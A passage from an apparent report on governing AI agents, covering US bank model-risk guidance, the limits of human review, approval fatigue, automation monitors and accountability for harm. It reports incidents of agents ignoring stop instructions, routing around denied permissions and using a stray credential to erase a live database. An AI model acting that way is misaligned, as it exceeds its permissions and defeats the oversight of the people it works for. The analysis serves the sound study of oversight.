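The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the original guidance in April 2011. Bankers know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank regulator, adopted it in 2017.

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a letter that summarises the guidance, defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. Banks were to validate every model, including those they bought, in three ways. For a model that predicts loan defaults, these would work roughly as follows:

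- **Conceptual soundness:** reviewers examine the design and ask why the model uses each variable, such as income or past missed payments, and what evidence supports the choice.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** staff check that the bank still uses the model as intended, and whether new products, customers or market conditions mean that it needs changing. They may also compare its estimates with those of another model.
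- **Outcomes analysis:** staff compare predictions with what happened. If the model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year, about 200 should do so. If 300 default, something is wrong, because chance alone would rarely take the number above 230, assuming that borrowers default independently.

Under the guidance, the people who built or used a model generally should not validate it. Its main principle was "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. This depends on reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer lacks the right incentives if their bonus depends on the model's launch, and lacks influence if managers can ignore them.

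The guidance also allowed for models that a bank could not fully test, for example because it lacked data. The bank then had to make sure senior managers knew the model's limitations, and to compensate by restricting its use or relying on other models as well.

### Fitting an AI agent into the 2011 rules

Suppose a bank uses an agent like the retailer's to settle disputed card payments. This agent probably would not have counted as a model in 2011, because it produces a decision rather than a quantitative estimate. But the bank would still have had to control it, because a footnote to the San Francisco letter said that approaches outside the definition of a model should also go through a rigorous control process.

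Conceptual soundness is the hardest of the three checks to apply. A reviewer can ask why a model that predicts loan defaults includes income, but nobody can explain the purpose of each of a language model's billions of parameters. Outcomes analysis partly works, because although the agent makes no forecasts, the bank can check its decisions against later evidence, such as a shop's proof of delivery. Wrong refusals are harder to find because some customers give up after being refused.

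Monitoring and effective challenge carry over with little change. The bank can sample the agent's decisions every day, and an independent reviewer can object to a launch whatever the technology.

SR 11-7 also asked banks to review each model at least once a year, and more often where warranted. If the supplier updates the agent's model every eight weeks, six new versions will arrive between annual reviews. A bank could have followed the guidance by testing each version.

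### The guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three regulators replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance. The Federal Reserve published it as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC published it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but is looser in several respects.

| | 2011 | April 2026 |
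|---|---|---|
| Review of models | At least once a year | Depends on the model, its purpose and how often it changes |
| Independence | Validators generally have no part in building or using the model | Quality of review matters more than organisational structure |
| Banks concerned | All that the regulators supervise, in proportion to size and model use | Mainly those with assets above $30 billion |
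| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

A footnote in the Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative and agentic AI models. The only reason it gives is that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers older kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that flags suspicious payments.

Under the same footnote, banks should still use their own risk management and governance to determine suitable controls for any tool that the guidance does not cover. This is close in substance to the 2011 footnote, although "appropriate" controls have replaced a "rigorous" process.

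The guidance sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers. Regulators will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, though the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says only that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. Stanley (2026) makes a similar point in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, arguing that regulators may find definitive guidance impractical while generative AI changes so fast, but banks still have to deal with the risks.

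The regulators also said they would soon issue a request for information, a formal call for comments, on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI. This was still only a plan in early July, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026), and it is unclear whether they have issued the request since. The exclusion was still in force in November, when the OCC repeated that the April principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

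### What examiners asked meanwhile

Bank examiners, the officials who inspect banks, did not wait for new guidance. By the middle of 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine examination, Tolomia reports, citing a Reuters story based on three unnamed people. Examiners asked

- what technical limits a bank had placed on its AI systems and how people reviewed the results,
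- whether it could shut a system down in an emergency, and who had the authority to step in,
- whether suppliers and their subcontractors met standards like those the bank itself had to meet,
- how the bank would disentangle itself from a supplier whose system was compromised, and
- whether AI tools were using information that nobody had authorised them to use.

The regulators treated this mainly as fact-finding and required no particular practices. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had said in May that regulators should assess whether their guidance was "fit for the future". In July she argued for lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI, as Campbell reported in *Bowman* (2026).

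State regulators went further towards a written method. On 16 September the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released a resource to help state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial firms, according to its press release (carried by Targeted News Service). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes it as a set of questions, documents and risk tiers, and notes that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number. The resource covers the generative systems that federal guidance leaves out (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026). By mid-November, states were making AI part of routine supervision and telling banks what to document about their use of it, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026).

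A week after the playbook came out, a group of attorneys general wrote to Congress. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that they wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance.

By October, regulators were worried about more than banks' own systems. In *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report that three US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed AI and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. That month the security company CrowdStrike said someone, probably in China, had used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's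 Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. Model risk management would not have covered the attacker's tools, because it deals with the models a bank chooses to use.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November the OCC published Bulletin 2026-54, a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. Its title, *Super Intelligence* (2026), is the term that US agencies must use for AI under an executive order, and the term covers the same technologies as before. The OCC says it prepared the document with the help of AI, and that a person reviewed and approved it.

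The framework groups sixteen components, such as privacy, testing and third-party risk, into six pillars. Two components, cybersecurity and human control, belong to two pillars each. The examples in the table apply the pillars to the agent that settles disputed card payments.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | It may refund up to $200 but may not close accounts |
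| Risk | What follows if an action is wrong | The bank loses money, or a customer loses a valid claim |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | The payment system rejects larger refunds |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | A named manager receives the error figures |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps working | Staff can take over the queue if the agent is off |
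| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work | Auditors test the refund limit after each update |

The framework suggests that a bank may classify each use of AI by its potential consequences, how much power to act the bank has given it, and the degree of human oversight. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

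The April guidance sorts systems differently. It excludes generative AI, as well as software that follows fixed rules with no statistical or financial theory behind them. Both systems in the OCC's example would therefore probably fall outside it, although one of them can move money. The guidance considers consequences only after a system has qualified as a model.

The framework also addresses non-determinism and updates. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explains that some principles of model risk management may still be instructive for generative and agentic AI. A bank may decide how often and how independently to check a system based on its non-determinism, its rate of change and its reliance on models that a supplier continuously updates. Monitoring may cover average performance and rare events that could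 cause serious harm. A bank may also plan for outside agents that contact it through its ordinary channels, such as a customer's AI agent that keeps resubmitting a refused claim.

The framework sets no expectations for banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks do not have to use it to assess themselves. Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Still, Morrison Foerster notes that the framework gives insight into what examiners may consider, and a bank that knows what its examiner may ask has a reason to prepare answers.

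### Did the exclusion avoid a misfit or leave a gap?

There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. If the guidance had asked banks to show the conceptual soundness of a rented language model, neither they nor their suppliers could have fully done so. Banks might have avoided useful systems or written long documents that proved little. Detailed rules written in April might also have been out of date by the autumn. The OCC expects to update its November framework regularly for the same reason.

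This argument is stronger against the 2011 guidance than against its replacement. Under the April text, a bank can already choose the timing and type of validation. According to the text, comparing some models with other models, or measuring their interpretability, may be more practical than evaluating their theory. A bank that urgently needs a model can use it before validating it, provided that the bank considers suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. A bank could have applied much of this to an AI agent. Seven months later, the OCC described some of the same principles as useful for generative AI, which suggests that the regulators could have covered generative AI in April with some adaptation.

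The exclusion also means that if a bank replaces a statistical model that scores loan applicants with a generative one, the guidance no longer covers the scoring, even though the decision has the same consequences for the applicant and the new system is probably harder to check. Lending laws and the bank's duty to choose suitable controls still apply, but the bank loses the detailed advice on how to validate the system.

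The practical effect of the exclusion is less clear, because the April guidance is not binding. Supervisors would not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it when using a traditional model, and they could act against a bank that ran any AI system unsafely, with or without the guidance. The exclusion left a gap in advice more than in legal power, but that gap still mattered to a bank that wanted to know what good practice looked like. Anthropic released three versions of its Opus model between the April guidance and the November framework, so a bank using Opus might have had to decide three times how to validate a new version without federal advice written for that purpose.

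### Are existing examination tools enough?

In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely, even though federal guidance stopped short of rules. Advisers to banks tend to agree. In *Preparing for AI Governance Examinations*, the accounting firm BNN notes that the council that coordinates US bank examinations has not issued an AI handbook, but BNN expects examiners to apply existing rules on suppliers, information security and compliance. It says many banks already have the basic controls and mainly need to find out where they are using AI.

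The questions examiners asked in mid-2026 support this view. Examiners could ask about shutdown procedures, suppliers and access to data without any new rule, because these are ordinary operational risks. For the disputed-payments agent, existing methods would cover the refund limit, the backup staff and the supplier's contract.

But a tool for asking questions doesn't give examiners a standard for judging the answers. Two banks could both answer "yes" when asked whether they have an emergency shutdown, even if one merely says it can switch the agent off and the other has practised doing so on a busy day with 2,000 claims waiting. Examiners also need to know how many test cases are enough for an agent and which updates call for a new assessment. Established guidance on suppliers or security was not written to settle those questions.

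Examiners may not yet have the necessary knowledge either. Independent Banker's *AI risk management guides for community banks* describes a glossary of AI terms that a partnership formed by the US Treasury produced for bank managers and examiners. It quotes one person involved in the discussion who said that people in supervision "are still learning". The states wrote a playbook and the OCC wrote a framework, which also suggests that examiners needed more guidance, since neither document would have been necessary if their existing tools had been enough. Both documents supplement those tools, however, and the OCC explicitly builds on existing risk management.

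Existing tools therefore look sufficient for finding out whether a bank has thought about an AI system and limited what the system can do, but not for deciding whether the bank's evidence about the system's behaviour is good enough. The attorneys general's appeal to Congress is a further sign of dissatisfaction, but it does not show that examinations have failed. The results of those examinations would be better evidence, but US regulators normally keep their findings on individual banks confidential.

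### Premise 4 inside and outside banking

The banking case supports premise 4 most clearly on validation. The regulators with the longest experience of checking models decided not to apply their standard guidance to generative and agentic AI, and more than six months passed before one of them published a substitute for its examiners. However, they cited novelty and speed as their reason and did not say that such systems were impossible to validate.

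The premise is weaker for the rest of the discipline. The November framework keeps lists of models in use, independent challenge, monitoring and restrictions on use, with more emphasis on how often a system changes. Periodic review that relies on understanding a model's design fits these systems worst. Banks can compensate by testing results more and setting tighter limits on what a system may do, though any test has statistical limits. The evidence therefore favours the narrower claim that one established validation method needs replacing for these systems, while most of the surrounding controls need adapting.

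Guidance describes what regulators hope to find, but banks may actually govern their agents better or worse than that. The question is becoming more urgent because JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, planned to deploy agents later in 2026 that can work for hours without human intervention, according to Tolomia.

Banks also differ from most deployers in the resources they have for validation and in the harm their errors can cause. A large bank has staff whose job is to validate models, and an examiner who will ask about the results. The retailer probably has neither, so if large banks are still working out how to validate an agent, the retailer is unlikely to have a settled method. But a bank's errors can leave people without homes or spread to other banks, while the refund agent can lose at most 200 euros on a request. The retailer can therefore accept weaker evidence for that agent than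 a bank should accept for one that decides on mortgages.

Much of the November framework would work outside banking without changes. The retailer could write down what its refund agent may do, name the manager responsible for it and practise switching it off. No examiner will check for effective challenge, so the retailer would have to arrange its own, for example by giving someone outside the refund team the authority to delay an update.

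## How much human oversight can cover

Independent challenge at banks happens mostly before a launch or an update. Once the refund agent is running, the retailer depends on people to catch what the tests missed. Premise 4 includes the claim that human oversight, meaning people's practical ability to notice, stop or correct what an AI system does, cannot cover systems like this one. The agent handles too much work for some kinds of oversight to be possible. Experiments also show that people miss many errors even when they look.

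### Three forms of oversight

A person can approve each action before the agent takes it, supervise the agent as it works and interrupt when something looks wrong, or review a sample of its decisions afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes people who approve actions as "in the loop" and those who supervise as "on the loop". It also describes people "over the loop", who set objectives and review aggregate performance, often using figures from samples.

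Only approval gives a person the chance to stop every mistake before it happens. Supervision limits the damage if the supervisor acts quickly enough. Reviewing a sample of cases comes too late to prevent mistakes in those cases, but it shows what kinds of mistake the agent makes. For the retailer, this delay matters more for payments than for refusals, because a wrong refusal is easier to correct.

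People are the main check on many current AI systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems. Of these, 74% relied primarily on human evaluation, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### The review load

Suppose an employee needs three minutes to read a customer's message, look up the order and check the decision against the refund policy. Reviewing all 2,000 cases would take 100 hours a day, which is the full working day of more than 12 people. Reviewing a 5% sample would take five hours. If the agent gets one case in 1,000 wrong, it makes about 20 mistakes every ten days, and reviewers checking the sample catch about one of them.

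| Share reviewed | Hours a day | Errors found a day if 1 in 100 is wrong | Errors found a day if 1 in 1,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 100 | 20 | 2 |

Supervision has the same problem. If requests arrive evenly around the clock, the agent gets one every 43 seconds, so even four people on duty at all times could not quite check each one. A single supervisor has to rely on alerts and sees only the cases they flag. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes interviews in which developers said they mostly spot-checked their agents' work. It also cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer, in which the choice of method had more effect on how many problematic actions people encountered than on their ability to correct them.

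Agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives the example of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 2,000 refunds a day, that would be a difference of nearly ten hours of review daily.

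### What a reviewer needs

The table assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. They need enough information, time and competence to come close to that, and they need the authority to stop the agent.

Approval requests often lack information the reviewer needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The request seems harmless because the recipient is on the approved list and the file name looks ordinary.

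Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each decide on 12 such requests, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests. When they saw the user's original instruction and a full log of events, they approved 32.5%. When a third display combined the same facts into a statement of what the action would do, they approved 24.2%. Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the difference between the log and the combined statement could be due to chance. The retailer's reviewers also need more information, because someone who sees only "refund 240 euros, damaged item" cannot know that a colleague has already sent a replacement.

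Better information takes time to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt, 33 with the assembled statement and 39 with the log. Participants also became slightly more likely to reject legitimate requests.

Competence in the task matters more than familiarity with AI for catching an agent's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that passed the visible checks. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 cases with usable results. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes where they didn't.

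Reviewers' authority to stop an agent has to work technically as well as on paper. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Refusing a single action may not be enough, because *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents look for another route when someone denies a request. The retailer's reviewers therefore need a switch that cuts the agent off from the payment system, and managers who accept a slower queue when reviewers use it. Without these, reviewers may be blamed for errors they had no real chance to prevent.

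### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of this bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

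A much larger randomised experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), tested what makes reviewers more or less careful. In it, 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and they rejected fewer figures, both correct and incorrect. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, but also rejected more correct figures.

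The kind of error made the largest difference. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers but only 31% of errors they couldn't recognise without understanding the rules. A refund reviewer would probably be better at spotting a wrong order number than at noticing that the agent had misread the policy on discounted goods. The retailer should also avoid a form that lets reviewers approve a decision with one click but makes them write a paragraph to overrule it.

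Some of this may reflect who takes part in experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it. Three used experts doing work like their own and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias used experts on familiar tasks. The retailer's refund staff are closer to those experts, although the mammogram results show that expertise does not always prevent bias.

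Better design can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation based on three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

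More help can also make reviewers overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of agents' steps and found that it raised users' confidence, especially when they were wrong. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five on 34 of the 43 tasks where they had left a hidden defect in place. The retailer therefore can't find out how good its reviewers are by asking them, but it could slip known errors into the review queue and count how many they catch.

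### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue occurs when people answer so many requests that they "stop paying close attention to what they're approving", in the words of Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users approve without reading. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they do object when a decision seems worth their attention.

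In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for a feature that replaces these requests with an automated check.

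Yan's preregistered experiment had a less extreme result. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones. A group that wrote standing rules in advance blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that came back to them. Participants reported a high sense of control under every arrangement.

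| Study | How common the bad cases were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 requests | 45% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden defects | 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Anthropic | 1 request per session | 14% |

The studies involved different people and tasks, so the table can't isolate the cause, but the lowest rate comes from the study in which bad cases were rarest. This fits the prevalence effect, in which people miss targets more often when they are rarer. In one study in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), individual reviewers missed more than half of the targets even when targets made up 10% of the items. The refund agent's errors might be a hundred times rarer. If its reviewers recognised 40% of the errors in front of them, they would find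 one in the 5% sample every 25 days instead of every ten.

Adding reviewers helps only if the retailer combines their judgements sensibly. If three people each independently catch 40% of errors, a majority vote catches 35%, which is worse than using one person. Investigating a case whenever at least one of them flags it would catch 78%, but it would cost three times as much as using one reviewer and produce more false alarms.

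A visible failure makes people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure. When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Both samples are small. Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing their first results, though practice may explain some of that.

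Many users find approval requests a burden and switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code fully auto-approve about 20% of sessions and experienced users give it more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work rather than from growing trust.

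### Narrow permissions and software that watches

People may not need to review everything an agent does if its permissions are narrow and other software monitors it. Software can check every action. In the test where people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89%, and its success rate did not fall during long sessions. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data each file came from. It detected 89% of 120 violations, and when it could block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43% to 5%.

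Such software can also save people's attention for the cases that need it. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a similar check in the coding tool Cursor. It blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and the agent can often find a safer way to proceed. Users face interruptions in only about 7% of conversations.

The objection is right that universal review is a poor goal. The refund agent's payment limit protects the retailer on all 2,000 requests, while a tired reviewer may protect it on very few. But the limit doesn't stop the agent from wrongly refusing refunds, and narrow permissions need upkeep. Anthropic describes its sandbox, an isolated environment for running commands, as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure it for each new capability.

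The monitoring software makes mistakes too. Anthropic's check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. If the monitor is itself a language model, it may misread the refund policy in the same way as the agent.

Reviewers who check only flagged cases will never find the errors the software misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for a US food-aid programme. When the software flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their accuracy target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 reached it when they also carried out ordinary reviews of other cases.

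The retailer could divide its five hours of review in the same way. Suppose software flags 80 cases a day, including one of the agent's two daily mistakes. Reviewing them takes four hours and finds up to one mistake a day, ten times as many as a random sample of 100 would. In the remaining hour, reviewers could check 20 of the 1,920 unflagged cases and would find a mistake about once every three months. The retailer would catch far more mistakes than by random sampling alone, but it would learn very slowly which mistakes the software misses.

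Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* and concluded that safeguards, including human oversight, must match the authority an organisation gives its AI. They expect a mismatch to cause either serious risk or needless friction, but present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

### Teams of agents

A retailer short of reviewers might have several agents check one another. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that this can make matters worse. They compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

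In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, programs built by teams caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than those built by single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. In another task, which involved a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at three points. Testing an agent alone, or on one task, is therefore a poor way to predict how a team of the same agents will behave on another task.

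Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, the psychologists' term for people failing to act because others could. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program and were less likely to test the whole program or fix problems they found. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. The explanation worked less well for the recommender.

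Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. A group chat did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, raised the share of sepsis cases that were caught by 26 percentage points over an ordinary team. When the manager agent also published a safety specification for the whole system, the gain was 32 points. The specification alone produced a smaller gain, apparently by making the agents more cautious.

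Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their coding tasks forced a choice between safety and cost that a refund agent may not face. Even so, if the retailer splits refunds between an agent that reads claims, one that applies the policy and one that pays, it should test the three together and make one of them responsible for whether the customer gets the right result.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

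An organisation that cannot review everything forever can start with full review and reduce it as evidence builds up. In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. The AI can also choose only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the state added two other AI pilots at the same time, for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy plans.

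If physicians found no errors in the *n* cases at a given stage, the rule of three would exclude failure rates above about 3/*n* for that stage.

| Patients | Physician's role | Highest failure rate consistent with a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription in advance | About 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | About 0.6% |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

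The order makes sense because physicians can prevent errors while they know least about the system. But the evidence at each step is modest. If the AI prescribed wrongly for one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients was affected. The bounds also assume that physicians recognise every wrong prescription. If they recognise only a share *d* of them, the bound becomes 3/(*nd*), so if physicians noticed half of the errors, the bounds would be 6% and 1.2%. These bounds may be acceptable for a short list of acne creams, but they would be much too weak for drugs that can kill.

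The retailer couldn't copy these numbers, because at 2,000 requests a day its agent would pass the 500th case within six hours of launch, long before any customer had disputed a refusal. It could give the agent 100 requests a day for the first 30 days, have an employee approve each decision, and leave the other 1,900 to staff. The review would take five hours a day. If reviewers found no errors in the 3,000 cases, the retailer could put the failure rate below about 0.1%, provided that they hadn't missed any. By then, the first customers whose claims the agent refused would have had a month to complain.

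## Who is accountable when an AI system causes harm

Some of the agent's mistakes will get through however carefully the retailer checks. According to the last part of premise 4, nobody is accountable for these mistakes because nobody chose or foresaw them.

### Answerability, liability and blame

Accountability combines answerability (having to explain what happened), liability (having to pay for it) and blame (being at fault), which can fall on different people. If one of the retailer's delivery drivers carelessly hits a customer's gate, the driver is to blame, but the retailer usually has to pay, and the customer will expect a manager to explain. So even if nobody is to blame for an AI agent's mistake, someone may still have to pay for it.

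### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument of this kind comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. Normally, he says, the operator of a machine is responsible for what it does as long as it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a flaw. If someone burns down their own house with an ordinary candle, that is their responsibility, but if the candle explodes, it is the manufacturer's. Machines that learn fit neither case:

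1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. A learning machine's behaviour comes from its training and surroundings, so nobody can fully inspect or predict it.
3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator therefore has enough control over some of what the machine does.
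4. So it is unfair to hold either of them responsible for those outcomes.

Matthias adds that society will not give up such machines, so the gap will keep growing. One of his examples is a lift that learns how people move around an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift will shorten waiting times overall, but could not have predicted this wait.

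His strongest cases are machines that keep learning while in use. The refund agent's model doesn't change between updates, so the retailer can at least test the version it is using. But premise 2 still largely applies, because nobody can work out the model's decisions from its parameters.

### The choice to use an unpredictable system

The main objection is that a lack of control does not rule out blame. A person who lets an untrained dog off its lead in a field of sheep cannot predict which sheep it will chase, but is still to blame for letting it off. Likewise, the retailer cannot control each of the agent's decisions, but it chose to use the agent, gave it access to payments and set the limit at 200 euros.

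Matthias partly concedes this in his footnotes. He says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without properly advertising its dangers, but he treats this as a separate matter and suggests that there may have been no safe alternative. The retailer cannot use the second point as a defence, because it could have kept its staff.

A related dispute is about how much a person must foresee to be held responsible. In another footnote, Matthias dismisses statistical predictions as "not a useful answer to the responsibility question", because they do not guarantee that a machine will make no errors. That standard seems too strict. If the retailer has measured an error rate of 1%, it knows that about 20 customers will get a wrong decision tomorrow, though not which ones. It has accepted those errors in return for speed, and can be held responsible for that choice.

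A smaller gap remains if the retailer tested the agent properly, limited its permissions and monitored it, but the agent still caused harm that nobody had reason to expect. Blaming anyone might be unfair, as it is after some ordinary accidents. Matthias notes that society sometimes holds nobody responsible for an accident and spreads the cost through insurance or taxes. He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is, because the law often requires people to pay for harm that was not their fault.

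### Many hands

Sometimes accountability is hard to assign because too many people contributed to the harm, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for AI agents may become too diffuse to have much effect.

*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in April 2026 to which several parties contributed. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, was using Cursor's coding agent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent ran into a credential problem while working in a test environment. As it looked for a way round the problem, it found a token for PocketOS's cloud storage in an unrelated file and used it to erase the live database. An investigator could reasonably question whoever left the token in that file, whoever gave the token permission to delete live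 data, the maker of the coding tool and the developer of the model.

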